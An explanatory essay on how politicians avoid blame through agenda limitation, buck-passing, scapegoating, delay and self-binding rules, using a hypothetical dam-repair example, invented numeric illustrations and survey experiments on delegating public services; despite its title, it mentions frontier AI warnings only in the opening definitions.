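# How politicians avoid blame by limiting the agenda, passing the buck and delaying, and what governments have done about frontier AI warnings

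## Why warnings of risk expose politicians to blame

Blame avoidance is what officeholders do to prevent, reduce or deflect blame. For example, a minister keeps an awkward question off the cabinet's agenda, a legislature leaves a painful choice to a commission, or a government postpones the date a law takes effect. Political scientists have studied blame avoidance as a subject of its own only since the 1980s, often in cases of welfare cuts, scandals and disasters. Since 2023 governments have also had to respond to warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk signal is a test result, an incident, an expert statement or a company disclosure suggesting that frontier AI could cause serious harm.

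Any warning is a problem for the politician who receives it, even if it turns out to be wrong, because of how voters react to losses and what blame consists of.

### Why blame weighs more than credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver made the central claim in this field. He argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias and respond more strongly to a loss, or the threat of one, than to a gain. Suppose a government takes $500 a year from each of a million households and gives $500 a year to each of another million. The gains equal the losses, but if Weaver is right, the households that lost money will be angrier at the next election than the others are grateful, and the government will lose support overall.

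Weaver concluded from this that politicians will sometimes give up discretion, the power to decide for themselves, even where using it would let them take credit. A finance minister who could announce a pension increase every spring may still prefer a formula that raises pensions automatically, because a minister who decides on increases may also have to announce a freeze, and the freeze would bring more blame than the increases had brought credit. Someone who cared mainly about credit would keep the power. Weaver argued that the same desire to avoid blame explains agenda limitation, scapegoating and buck-passing.

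Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, distinguishes two psychological tendencies. The first is loss aversion, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which means that people are more sensitive to a past or possible loss than to a gain of the same size. The second is negativity bias in the narrow sense, which means that people notice negative information more than positive information. Loss aversion explains why those who lose from a decision are so angry about it, and negativity bias helps to explain why everyone else hears about their anger. Weaver's 1986 article used "negativity bias" for the reaction to losses, and most writers since have used it for both tendencies.

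Voters get some of their reasons to blame politicians from opponents, interest groups and partisan media, which can supply them easily. Weaver gives the example of a tax increase on the rich, which one side describes as asking the wealthiest to pay their fair share and the other as penalizing people who create jobs. Officeholders therefore have to consider who will get to describe a decision as well as the harm it might do. Weaver thinks this pressure has grown in the United States. For about forty years after the Second World War, American politicians could win support at home by handing out benefits and claiming the credit. Slower growth and the rising cost of pensions and health care for an ageing population then left them less to hand out, while polarized parties and close national elections made attacks on the other side more rewarding. Weaver was writing in 2013 and only about the United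 States, so his account is not direct evidence of how ministers in London, Brussels or Canberra behave.

### What blame consists of

Researchers in this field conventionally define blame as the combination, at a given time, of perceived avoidable harm and perceived responsibility for that harm (Hood, Jennings and Copeland, *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*).

Under this definition, people blame an officeholder only if they believe that something bad happened, that it could have been prevented, and that the officeholder had a part in it. If they believe that no one could have prevented it, they may grieve or be frightened, but they have no one to blame. If they believe that it was preventable but that the officeholder had no part in it, they look for someone else to blame. An officeholder under attack can therefore either dispute the harm, by arguing that it was small, justified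 or unavoidable, or admit the harm and dispute responsibility for it.

The definition includes the word "perceived" because blame depends on what people believe, which may differ from the facts. A minister can attract a great deal of blame despite doing everything right, or escape it despite gross negligence if nobody finds out. The definition also refers to a point in time because beliefs change. A decision that drew no criticism when a government made it can draw a lot five years later, after an accident prompts journalists to look through the records.

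### What a warning changes

Those files are where the warning sits. It bears on both parts of blame.

*Blame Games* (Resodihardjo, 2023) describes how, after a crisis, people ask what caused it, how the authorities handled it and whether anyone could have prevented it. Officials could once call a natural disaster such as a flood an act of God, but Resodihardjo finds that this answer works less and less well in societies that rely on government to deal with risk. After a flood, people now ask why nobody told them in time to leave. If somebody had warned of the disaster, the answer is weaker still, because the disaster is harder to pass off as bad luck and people can ask what the government did in the meantime.

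The second part is responsibility. "Nobody told us" is a decent excuse if it is true. A date-stamped letter addressed to a minister removes that excuse, because it shows that the minister knew, or at least could have known. According to Resodihardjo, people assign more blame when a similar crisis has happened before, since those in charge could have learned from the first one. Applying this finding to warnings is an inference, but it seems reasonable because in both cases the officeholder had information and time.

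A warning may also change who takes the blame. Brändström and Kuipers, whose work Resodihardjo draws on, argue that blame tends to stop at the operational level, with a plant manager or a duty officer, when people see an event as a one-off, but moves up to ministers when they see it as a sign of a larger problem. A prior warning about the larger problem makes it hard to see the event as a one-off. That too is an inference from their argument, but it suggests that warnings are more dangerous to the people at the top than to those who run things day to day.

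A warning does not always show that a politician deserves blame. Governments receive many warnings, most of them about things that never happen, and some contradict each other. After a disaster, it is easy to pick out the one memo that was right and forget the many that were wrong. A vague warning ("this technology could be dangerous") also proves much less about what an official knew than one that gives a mechanism and a date. And a warning can help a politician who wants to act, by providing expert backing for a costly decision.

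### Acting or waiting

So a warning forces a choice that did not exist before, or at least was not visible before.

Acting on a warning imposes an immediate and certain loss on people who know they are affected, such as those who must pay for a flood wall or comply with a new rule. The benefit is uncertain, because the disaster might never have happened anyway. If it doesn't happen, critics can call the government alarmist, and it is very hard to prove them wrong, because a harm that a good policy prevented looks exactly like one that was never going to occur. Waiting imposes no immediate loss and brings blame only if the harm arrives.

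Two episodes in American pension policy, which Weaver describes for another purpose, show how much it matters how soon the harm is expected. In 1983 Congress passed legislation that stabilized Social Security, the federal pension system, for several decades. Without it the programme would have been unable to pay full benefits within a few months, yet the commission that prepared the reform still came close to failing. In 2005 President George W. Bush pointed to a more distant deficit in the programme and accused the Democrats of failing to face up to it. They replied that his plan for individual investment accounts created new risks and did not restore the programme's solvency. Waiting was dangerous when the harm was close and nearly certain, but when it was distant, the person proposing to act became the target. The two plans also differed a good deal in substance, so timing cannot be the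 whole explanation.

A small calculation makes the structure clearer. The numbers are invented; this is the author's illustration and comes from no study. Suppose that acting on a warning costs an officeholder 6 units of blame, for certain, and removes the danger. Waiting costs nothing unless the harm comes, so its expected cost is

expected blame from waiting = probability of harm × perceived responsibility × perceived avoidable harm

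where responsibility runs from 0 (nobody connects the officeholder with the harm) to 1 (everybody does). Set the harm at 100.

| Situation | Probability | Responsibility | Expected blame from waiting | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger looks remote | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4 | Wait |
| Danger looks more likely | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | Act |
| Same danger, decision delegated | 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 | Wait |

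In the first row, the officeholder waits because waiting brings less blame (4) than acting (6). A warning then raises the probability to 0.2, which increases the blame for waiting to 16, so a politician who cares only about blame will act. So far, fear of blame is useful because it pushes the officeholder to take a serious danger seriously.

The third row is where it goes wrong. The officeholder hands the decision to an agency, and people come to see the agency as mainly responsible. Perceived responsibility drops from 0.8 to 0.25, the expected blame from waiting drops to 5, and waiting is the cheaper course again. Nothing has happened to the danger. The expected harm to the public is 0.2 × 100 = 20 both before and after the delegation, and only the politician's share of the blame has changed. (The agency might of course deal with the danger itself, and deal with it better than the politician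 would have. The example assumes that it does not.)

An officeholder whose responsibility is 0.8 is better off waiting only if the probability of harm is below 0.075. Delegation that lowers responsibility to 0.25 raises that threshold to 0.24, so for any danger with a probability between those two figures, delegating is enough to make waiting the better choice. Playing down the harm can have the same effect. If the probability is 0.2 and responsibility stays at 0.8, an officeholder who can persuade people that the avoidable harm was below 37.5, instead of 100, is also better off waiting.

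The assumption that acting removes the danger favors acting. Suppose instead that a new law only halves the probability, from 0.2 to 0.1. The officeholder then takes 6 units of blame now and can expect 8 more later, for a total of 14, compared with 16 for waiting. Acting still brings less blame, but a law that drew slightly more blame at the outset would reverse the result. Half-effective measures are therefore unattractive to politicians trying to minimize blame, even when the measures would spare the public a great deal of harm.

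### What the calculation leaves out

Real officeholders do not count units of blame, and they have other things on their minds.

Conscience is the most obvious omission. A minister who believes there is a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe may act to prevent it and accept the political damage. Conscience can also lead an official to wait, if they honestly think that the danger is remote and that the remedy would hurt people. From the outside, this looks the same as the case in the first row of the table.

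Ideology also matters. Some politicians already thought, before any particular warning reached them, that regulating new technology usually does more harm than good, and others thought the reverse. Partisanship may also make blame fall unevenly, because voters who will never desert a party pose little threat to its politicians, even if records show they were warned. *Blame avoidance in polarized societies* (2024), a chapter on electorates that have split into hostile camps, argues that elections there become contests between identities more than judgements on policies and outcomes, and that blame could then work quite differently from what existing theory predicts.

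The officeholder might also expect credit for success. If that credit were worth 3 units, the net loss from acting would fall from 6 to 3, and even the remote danger in the first row would be worth acting on. Weaver's claim implies that credit should count for less than blame of the same size. If it counts for half, the net loss is 4.5, and the officeholder would again choose to wait. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much more blame counts than credit, which cannot be calculated from Weaver's general claim.

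Some politicians even want blame. Flinders and Hinterleitner (2025), in *The politics of blame-seeking*, challenge the assumption that blame always harms the person who receives it. They argue that where many voters are dissatisfied with democracy and distrust conventional politics, a politician can deliberately provoke one part of society and use the backlash to show that they are willing to break the rules or side with the marginalized. Their case study is Boris Johnson's rise to become British prime minister. Such a politician might benefit from being accused of ignoring experts. The argument does not refute Weaver, since one career cannot show how most officeholders behave, but it does mean that blame is not a loss for every politician.

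Researchers have not settled how well Weaver's claim describes politicians' motives. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, observes that analysts of public policy often invoke the motives of claiming credit and avoiding blame but understand neither well. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can see that a government waited, and often what it said at the time, but can rarely tell whether it would have acted if it had faced no risk of blame.

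## The strategies for avoiding blame and how each works

What officeholders do to avoid blame is much easier to describe than their motives, which are hard to observe. Weaver's 1986 article lists eight strategies, most of them familiar from ordinary politics. Later writers still use several of his informal names for them.

| Strategy | What the officeholder does | Part of blame it lowers |
|---|---|---|
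| Limit the agenda | Keeps the issue from coming up for decision | Harm and responsibility |
| Redefine the issue | Finds a new option or description that spreads or hides the losses | Harm |
| Throw good money after bad | Pays to spare a group from a loss | Harm |
| Pass the buck | Hands the decision to someone else | Responsibility |
| Find a scapegoat | Directs the blame at someone else | Responsibility |
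| Jump on the bandwagon | Switches to the popular side | Responsibility |
| Circle the wagons | Shares the decision with as many others as possible | Responsibility |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Ties their own hands in advance | Responsibility |

The right-hand column sorts the strategies by harm and responsibility, the two parts of blame in the definition from Hood and colleagues. Weaver did not sort them this way, and a few entries are debatable. Delay is not listed as a separate strategy and entered the typology mainly through later work.

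To compare the strategies, suppose engineers write to a minister that a large dam could fail in a wet winter. Repairing it would mean draining the reservoir, leaving several hundred farms without water for two summers. The farmers would be certain to lose out and would know whom to blame, while the flood may never come.

### Keeping the issue off the agenda

In *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) treat an issue as being on the political agenda once officeholders can no longer ignore public or media attention to it and have to take a position. Agenda limitation means keeping an issue from reaching that point. A minister could leave a dam that needs repairs off the cabinet's agenda, or tell officials to settle the matter among themselves. In a legislature, a committee chair can never schedule the bill that would pay for the repairs, so that no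 member has to vote on it.

This lowers both parts of blame. People who have never heard of the cracks see no harm to complain about, and because nobody made a decision, no vote or signature connects a particular politician with the dam. Agenda limitation, if it works, prevents an argument about blame, whereas politicians use most of the other strategies when they expect one.

Officeholders can also let a decision happen but make it hard to see. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of Switzerland, where economic integration with the European Union is contentious. Scholars there have noticed that the government increasingly concludes international agreements behind closed doors and adapts national law to European rules only indirectly, to keep the subject from becoming a fight between parties. Governments that cut welfare benefits have a similar reason to choose technical changes that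 few people notice.

To limit the agenda, an officeholder needs information and formal authority. A minister must know which of the department's hundreds of files is dangerous, and ministers are often surprised. They also need the authority to control the timetable. But even a government with complete control of parliamentary time cannot stop newspapers, courts, opposition parties or extreme weather from drawing attention to a subject. Hinterleitner and Sager add that some policies are so prominent that carefully adjusting their details will not make them much less visible.

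The officeholder gives up any credit for solving the problem, since the public never learned that there was one. The larger cost comes if the dam fails. The engineers' letter is still in the files, with no record of anyone having weighed it, and the minister will probably be in a worse position than one who discussed the letter openly and decided against repairs. So agenda limitation makes blame less likely but may make it heavier when it comes. There is a cost to the public too, because people who never hear about a danger cannot point out that the minister has misjudged it. (Every government has to keep most issues off its agenda, of course. A cabinet that discussed every warning would have time for nothing else.)

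### Passing the buck

A politician passes the buck by giving an unwelcome decision to another body, such as a central bank, an independent regulator or a temporary commission. For example, a minister who has to decide how to share a reservoir's water might appoint a panel of engineers and announce that the government will follow its ruling. Farmers who lose their water will be just as angry as if the minister had decided, but some of them will be angry with the panel.

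Officeholders can also make a decision themselves but use someone else's authority to justify it. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who decide whether to release potentially dangerous criminals early, and who often rely on commissions of experts. The officials remain politically responsible for the release, but if the prisoner reoffends, they can say they took expert advice.

An officeholder can pass the buck only if they have the formal authority to do so and someone will accept it. Subordinates and neighbouring departments sometimes resist because they expect to be blamed. Ministers also can't delegate every hard decision, because they would have little left to do. And a politician who delegates a decision loses control of the result. A panel asked to decide on a repair, for example, may order the most expensive one or none at all.

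This loss of control can be useful to politicians. Weaver returned to buck-passing in 2013 and presented it as a way for American politicians to escape stalemate, because a commission can let them carry out an unpopular policy that they privately want. His best example is military base closures. A closure takes jobs from one district, giving its representative a strong reason to fight it, while the savings are spread across all taxpayers, few of whom will notice. If Congress decided base by base, members could protect each other's bases and close hardly any.

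Congress therefore let commissions choose which bases to close. Each commission's list took effect unless Congress voted to reject it, so no member had to vote for a closure. Congress also had to accept or reject each list as a whole. Otherwise, one member could have tried to remove a base, another would have asked for the same favour, and the list would have fallen apart. A representative whose district lost a base could still denounce the closure and vote against the list, knowing that it would probably go through anyway. Several rounds of closures worked this way, and Weaver considers them a substantial success.

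The 1983 commission on Social Security was a less complete case of passing the buck, because some of its members were elected politicians and Congress still had to pass legislation based on its recommendations. The programme was also so close to running short of money that it is hard to say how much the commission contributed and how much the deadline did.

The Bowles-Simpson commission on reducing the federal deficit failed because it did not get the supermajority of its members that its rules required before it could formally submit recommendations to Congress. Unlike the base-closing lists, which took effect if Congress did nothing, the commission's plan died without action.

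In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed a commission on Social Security reform and required its members to agree in advance to five principles that he supported. Democrats said that he had stacked the commission and that its findings would be illegitimate. The commission presented several options instead of one recommendation, because a single proposal could have become a target before the 2002 elections. The commission therefore avoided blame too, and the decision went back to the politicians.

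Weaver thinks commissions fail far more often than they succeed, mainly because of disagreement about goals. A commission needs strong procedural protection, like the rule against amending the base-closing lists, to move policy away from the status quo. But Congress will grant that protection only if neither party is very afraid of what the commission might recommend.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose both parties want fewer bases but disagree about which to close. Compared with doing nothing, one list is worth 3 to the first party and 1 to the second, and another list is worth the reverse. Both parties gain whichever list the commission picks, so both can safely promise not to block it. Now suppose the commission has to deal with the deficit, and the first party wants spending cuts while the second wants higher taxes. A package of cuts is worth 4 to the first party and minus 5 to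 the second, and a package of tax increases is worth the reverse. If each outcome is equally likely, each party expects (4 − 5) / 2 = −0.5 from promising not to block the result. Both will refuse, even if both think the deficit is too high, and the commission will only be able to publish a report. Loss aversion would also make them refuse in some cases where they expected a small gain.

A commission can protect politicians from voters' anger about something both parties are prepared to accept. Weaver calls this a "collective fig leaf". A commission cannot make parties agree on what they want, so it is least useful for the disputes politicians find hardest.

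National politicians can also leave a divisive question to state or local governments. Weaver treats this as experimentation, separately from buck-passing, and sees advantages in it, since state trials have produced useful evidence about support for low-income families. But states gain a stake in the policies they adopt, which may make it hard to impose a uniform national policy later, even if some states' choices turn out better than others.

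### Finding a scapegoat

Scapegoating shifts blame to someone else without transferring the power to decide. After a dam fails, for example, a minister might say that the regional inspector should have raised the alarm sooner. This works if people believe the inspector was responsible and blame the minister less as a result, even if the inspector never had the power to drain the reservoir.

Politicians often prepare to shift blame before anything goes wrong. Hansson (2016), in *Blame Avoidance in Government Communication*, notes that officeholders may delegate tasks that are likely to cause offence to suitable scapegoats. Delegation reduces the minister's responsibility at the time and provides someone to blame later. The more public bodies and private contractors take part in a project, the more scapegoats there are to choose from. When a large government project runs late and over budget,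 outsiders find it hard to see which of the many participants caused the problem.

Scapegoating works only if the scapegoat is plausibly linked to the harm and the officeholder is far enough removed from it. If a dam fails, a minister who visited it and personally approved the inspection schedule will struggle to blame the inspector. Hinterleitner and Sager expect voters to accept an account of events more readily from a politician they already like and trust. Ministers can also become scapegoats, because a prime minister may dismiss one to make the government more popular. A minister who loses the prime minister's support has little chance of staying in office.

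Blaming someone also means admitting that the harm could have been prevented. Once a minister says the inspector should have prevented the flood, the minister can no longer call it an act of God. People may then ask who appointed the inspector and who cut the inspection budget. The inspector may also dispute the accusation, possibly by producing the engineers' letter. And if the real fault lay in the rules for inspecting dams, dismissing the inspector won't make other dams safer.

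### Putting the decision off

The typology includes two kinds of delay, postponing a decision and deferring the costs of one the government has already made. Hinterleitner and Sager, summarizing Hood's (2011) book on blame in government, list postponement with delegation and diffusion as ways of shifting responsibility. They also draw on the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold (1990), who studied how members of the US Congress write policies so that the benefits come early and the costs come later or are spread thinly across many people.

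The minister with the dam could order another survey, due after the next election, which would postpone the decision and let the farmers keep their water for now. Or the government could pass a law this year that requires repairs to begin in six years. It could then claim credit for dealing with the danger, and the farmers' loss would come under a later government.

At first, delay mainly lowers perceived harm, because nobody has lost anything yet. Over time it also lowers perceived responsibility. Voters notice early effects more easily than late ones, and by the time the reservoir is empty they may not remember who voted for the law. The minister may also have changed jobs or retired.

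This last possibility can make delay less risky for the officeholder than for the public. Suppose the dam has a 3 per cent chance of failing each winter. If the government puts off the repairs for four winters, the chance that the dam fails before repairs begin is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 per cent. A minister who expects to leave after one winter faces only a 3 per cent chance of being in office when it fails. Officials who spend their whole careers in the department have more reason to worry about the delay than the politician who orders it.

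Delay overlaps with several strategies on Weaver's list, which may be why he did not list it separately. Appointing a commission passes the buck and delays a decision by a year or two, and an issue the government has put off is also off the agenda for the moment.

To delay, an officeholder needs control over the timetable, a reason that people will accept (usually that the evidence is incomplete), and no hard deadline. Congress faced such a deadline over Social Security in 1983. The main drawback of delay is that the danger continues and may grow, and the remedy may become more expensive. Delay also leaves a record of when the officeholder chose to wait, which looks bad if the harm arrives in the meantime. But waiting can also produce useful information. If the new survey might show that the dam is sound, waiting for it could save the farmers two ruined summers.

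### Changing the losses or sharing the decision

Politicians who redefine an issue replace a choice that has obvious losers with one whose losers are harder to see. The minister might stop talking about draining the reservoir and propose a regional water programme, in which every household pays a small levy and a new pipeline supplies the farms during the repairs. The farmers lose much less, and few households will organize against a small charge. This strategy requires an available alternative, and it fails if the public adopts opponents' description of the plan, such as "water tax". The alternative often costs more in total than the option it replaced, because the minister chose it for how it distributes the losses.

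A government throws good money after bad when it keeps paying to protect a group from a loss, for example by subsidizing a shipyard that will never make a profit. The subsidy does reduce the harm to the workers, but only while the money lasts. Weaver's strategy does not depend on the mistake, studied by psychologists, of putting more resources into a failing course of action because so much has already been invested in it. A minister may know that the shipyard has no future and still prefer the subsidy to the headlines about its closure. The bill and the number of people who depend on the payments both grow every year, which makes the subsidy harder to stop.

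Jumping on the bandwagon means switching from an unpopular position to a popular one before being blamed. It is easier where parties allow their members to dissent. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that party discipline is stronger in Britain, Germany and Switzerland than in the United States, so individual politicians in those three countries have less reason to break with the party line to please their own voters. Politicians who switch risk being accused of inconsistency. Weaver notes that Republicans in the United States who have pledged never to support a tax increase cannot agree to one later without looking like liars, hypocrites or flip-floppers.

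Politicians who "circle the wagons" take an unpopular decision together, so that each bears less of the responsibility and none can easily attack the others. Party leaders typically negotiate in private and then present the result to the public as the best deal available. They need nearly everyone to stay in, because a member who leaves early can ruin the arrangement for the others by claiming to have opposed the deal all along.

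The budget talks between President Barack Obama and John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, showed how hard it is to reach a large deal. Each negotiator had to persuade his own party's legislators that what they gained was worth what they gave up. Loss aversion made this harder because legislators gave more weight to their losses than to their gains. Republicans wanted larger spending cuts in return for any tax increase than Democrats would accept, and Democrats wanted larger tax increases in return for any spending cut than Republicans would accept. If legislators on both sides refuse to accept losses relative to the status quo, only modest deals are possible.

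### Tying one's own hands

Politicians using the strategy that Weaver called "stop me before I kill again" support a rule that removes an opportunity to win credit. Suppose a legislator thinks pensions are already too expensive, but knows that voting against an increase would bring her a great deal of blame. She can avoid the vote by supporting an automatic formula for pensions or a limit on spending. When pensioners complain, she can truthfully reply that the law does not allow an increase. Like agenda limitation, this strategy prevents an awkward vote, but it does so through a public rule.

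Automatic triggers are a common form of this. The legislature chooses a measure, such as the size of a pension fund's deficit, and a formula for what happens when it reaches a certain level. The change then takes effect unless the legislature votes to stop it. Several European countries use triggers to cut public pension benefits, raise payroll taxes or raise the retirement age as people live longer or the system's finances get worse. Weaver says that policymakers want these changes but also want "clean hands" when they happen. The changes come long after the vote that authorized them, so triggers are also a form of delay.

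Like commissions, triggers require some agreement about goals, because the parties must decide in advance what the trigger will do. For Social Security, Weaver expects Republicans would choose a higher retirement age or lower benefits, while Democrats might prefer some increase in payroll taxes. A trigger that acts on many programmes at once is also crude, because it cannot set priorities among them.

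Even after the parties agree, politicians can turn a trigger off as easily as they turned it on, and Weaver finds that they often do. In both Sweden and Germany, politicians softened automatic pension cuts before an election, though they did not cancel them completely. They intervene because anyone who stops a cut when it is near can claim credit for rescuing pensioners. The trigger was supposed to remove that kind of temptation by letting the legislature impose a cut without acting.

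American politicians have also used triggers as a threat. Under budget sequestration, spending cuts take effect across many programmes if Congress fails to agree on something better. The cuts are meant to be so painful that both parties will compromise to avoid them. Obama and congressional Republicans backed away from sequestration when it was due to begin on January 1, 2013. By then the threat seemed to have done damage already, with suppliers cutting production and companies and individuals rushing to reduce their taxes while nobody knew what Congress would do. Weaver thinks politicians should avoid this approach as much as possible.

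### Hood's three families

Weaver's list is based on politicians' policy decisions and is less useful for explaining how press officers, inspectors and middle managers avoid blame. Hood covers them by sorting strategies into three families, according to what people change to avoid blame.

Presentational strategies change what people hear about an event. Hood describes winning the argument, drawing a line, changing the subject and keeping a low profile. After the flood, the minister might argue that no dam could have survived so much rain, apologize once and refuse to discuss it further, announce something unrelated on the day the report comes out, or stay away from the cameras. Hansson gives the example of an officeholder who evades a journalist's question because any answer would imply blame.

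Agency strategies change who is formally responsible. They include buck-passing, circling the wagons and delegating to a potential scapegoat. "Agency" here means both acting through others and government agencies.

Policy strategies, which Hood also calls operational, change what an organization does and how. In *The Blame Game*, a review of Hood's book, Boerbaitz gives strict protocols as an example, and Hansson describes rigid working routines that leave individuals little discretion. If an inspector must follow a forty-item checklist and completes it, nobody can accuse the inspector of bad judgement. But an inspector who notices a crack somewhere the checklist doesn't cover has less reason to report it.

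The families of strategies overlap. Hinterleitner and Sager, for example, class postponement as an agency strategy because it shifts responsibility, but they class policies with deferred costs as policy strategies. Presentational strategies can dispute either the harm or the responsibility for it, while agency strategies mainly affect who is held responsible. Operational strategies can affect either perceived harm or responsibility, and some also reduce the actual harm, as when a good checklist prevents accidents.

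Hood also argues that avoiding blame sometimes benefits the public. According to Boerbaitz, Hood thinks accusations and counter-accusations can teach people about the workings of parts of government they would otherwise never hear about. An agency director who responds to a failure by giving some powers to an advisory board may both deflect future blame and improve the agency, so it can be a mistake to insist that only one of these was the purpose. Boerbaitz replies that this makes Hood's main thesis hard to apply, because the same structure is consistent with both motives.

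### Before and after an event becomes blameworthy

The strategies also differ in when officeholders can use them. Hinterleitner and Sager separate anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance, using Machiavelli's image of a prince who must be a fox to recognize traps and a lion to frighten wolves. An officeholder acts like the fox before an event becomes a public issue, trying not to get caught, and afterwards has to fight in the open like the lion.

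Their model has two stages. An event may go unnoticed or it may become blameworthy, meaning that it reaches the political agenda and attracts blame. Call the probability of this *p*. A blameworthy event may then have consequences for the officeholder, such as resignation, demotion or a ruined reputation, or it may have none. Call the probability of consequences *q*, so that the probability of escaping them is 1 − *q*. It follows that

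probability that the officeholder suffers consequences = *p* × *q*

If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5, the officeholder has a 20 per cent chance of suffering consequences. Halving either probability cuts this to 10 per cent, and halving both cuts it to 5. Agenda limitation, low visibility and deferred costs lower *p*. Delegation mainly lowers *q*, because it gives the officeholder someone else to point to if blame arises.

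The strategies can also interfere with each other. Suppose the minister hides the engineers' letter, which halves *p* from 0.4 to 0.2. If the letter comes out anyway, the fact that the minister hid it could raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of consequences is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so hiding the letter has reduced it by only two percentage points. (These numbers are invented too, and Hinterleitner and Sager do not model this effect.)

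Once the event has become blameworthy, officeholders can work only on *q*, and they have fewer ways to do it. New delegations and procedures take time to set up, and a minister who hands dam safety to an independent regulator the week after a flood will not convince many people. Officeholders therefore rely mostly on presentation. They can also launch an inquiry, propose a symbolic reform or demote a subordinate, if they have the authority. Skill in argument and the support of the party and the head of government become important.

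An opposition party has limited speaking time and media access, so it concentrates on the few events likely to do the government the most damage, especially shortly before an election. The institutional setting affects how easily its accusations succeed. In a federal country such as the United States or Germany, more levels of government take part in most policies, so Hinterleitner and Sager expect national leaders there to distance themselves from a failure more easily than leaders in Britain.

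An officeholder in the middle of a scandal will use every available resource to survive it. Before a scandal, officeholders have more reason to hold back, because most strategies for avoiding blame in advance also mean giving up credit. A minister who delegated a reform or made it less visible cannot easily boast about it when it succeeds. Hinterleitner and Sager conclude that officeholders will put more effort into avoiding blame in policy areas prone to crises and political conflict.

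Adding credit to the model shows where the balance changes. Suppose the officeholder loses 100 units from consequences and gains 10 units of credit from every event that attracts no blame. Delegation reduces *q* from 0.5 to 0.25, but the officeholder then gets only 2.5 units of credit for a success.

| Policy area | *p* | Expected result if the officeholder keeps the decision | Expected result if the officeholder delegates it |
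|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to crises | 0.4 | −20 + 6 = −14 | −10 + 1.5 = −8.5 |
| Quiet | 0.05 | −2.5 + 9.5 = 7 | −1.25 + 2.4 = about 1.1 |

In the quiet area, the officeholder does better by keeping the decision and taking the credit. In the area prone to crises, delegating is better, although the officeholder still expects to lose overall. With these figures, the two choices are equally good when *p* is about 0.23. A credible warning can push an issue past that point, so a minister who chose to run dam safety last year may prefer to delegate it to an independent regulator this year.

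## Evidence on whether the strategies reduce blame

Researchers have tried to measure how much blame politicians avoid by handing a responsibility, such as dam safety, to an independent regulator. They describe the same failure to different people, changing only who was in charge, and ask how much the politicians are to blame.

### Who runs the street repairs

James, Jilke and colleagues, in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,000 people in England. Participants imagined living in a town where elected politicians used taxes to pay for street maintenance. They rated the quality of badly damaged streets in three photographs at an average of 8.57 out of 100, so there was little doubt that the service had failed.

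Each participant then read one of four notices, supposedly from the local government's website. One didn't say who ran the repairs, and the other three named either the politicians, a unit inside the local government, or a private company under contract. After reading the notice, participants rated how much they blamed the politicians, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The researchers assigned 250 people to each notice at random, so any difference in average blame between the groups should come from the notice or from chance.

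| Who ran the repairs, according to the notice | Average blame of politicians | Difference from "politicians" |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 80.60 | |
| Private company | 77.90 | −2.70 |
| Unit inside the local government | 76.44 | −4.16 |
| No information | 75.44 | −5.16 |

Delegating to the unit inside the local government reduced blame by 4.16 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 0.53 to 7.80. The reduction from contracting out to the private company was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. James and colleagues concluded that politicians can reduce blame by delegating to public managers, but not by contracting out.

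Even the significant reduction of 4 points is small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual answers (about 21 points). The four notices together explain about 1 per cent of the variation in blame. People who knew that someone else managed the repairs still gave the politicians 76 out of 100 for blame. The researchers argue that a modest reduction could still matter, because people tend to complain or vote against incumbents only when they are very dissatisfied.

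The people who read nothing about who ran the repairs blamed the politicians least. Delegation therefore reduced blame only in comparison with politicians who were visibly in charge. A mayor risks more blame by promising to fix the roads personally, but announcing that a separate unit runs the repairs does not measurably reduce blame if the mayor never claimed to run them.

### Why a larger study reached a different conclusion

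Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private company did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea, as the researchers had expected because of cultural differences.

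The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the English experiment, delegating to the private company lowered average blame by 2.70 points. The published figures imply a confidence interval from a reduction of about 6.3 points to an increase of about 0.9, so the result was compatible with no effect, but also with a larger reduction than the in-house unit produced. James and colleagues mention in a note that the two reductions do not differ significantly. The experiment therefore didn't justify the conclusion that only one kind of delegation reduces blame.

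If contracting out reduces blame by 2.70 points, an experiment with 250 people in each group would find a significant effect only about three times in ten. A larger study would be more likely to find it, although Walker and colleagues had to spread their participants over several places.

Another possible explanation is that people in England distrusted contractors when the first study took place. James and colleagues cite a 2012 poll in which 40 per cent of respondents were concerned about private companies being involved in public services, and 27 per cent about charities and voluntary organizations. Someone who dislikes private contractors may blame politicians for hiring one. If attitudes later softened, the same notice could have begun to reduce blame.

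American evidence fits the replication better than the original conclusion. In *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?* by Lee and Kim (2024), more than 1,500 Americans tended to blame public bodies less for a failed service when a public-private partnership delivered it than when the government delivered it alone. Letting citizens help design the service also reduced blame, but only when the government delivered the service itself.

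Most likely, contracting out protects politicians from blame a little, but the first experiment was too small to detect the effect reliably. The size of the effect probably depends on what people think of the contractor.

### Delegating an unfair choice in the laboratory

Participants in these surveys had no personal stake in Normaltown's potholes. Economists have studied delegation in games played for money, where people who feel badly treated can respond.

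*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) uses a game with four players. The first player can divide a sum of money equally, or unequally so that the first and second players get more than the other two. The first player can also hand the decision to the second, who profits just as much from the unequal division. The third and fourth players can then punish either of the first two, or both. Bartling and Fischbacher treat punishment as a measure of whom these players hold responsible.

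In experiments, delegating a decision shifted responsibility to the person who made the final choice, even though that person had an obvious interest in the unfair result. The experiments also showed that the wish to shift responsibility can be a strong motive for delegating.

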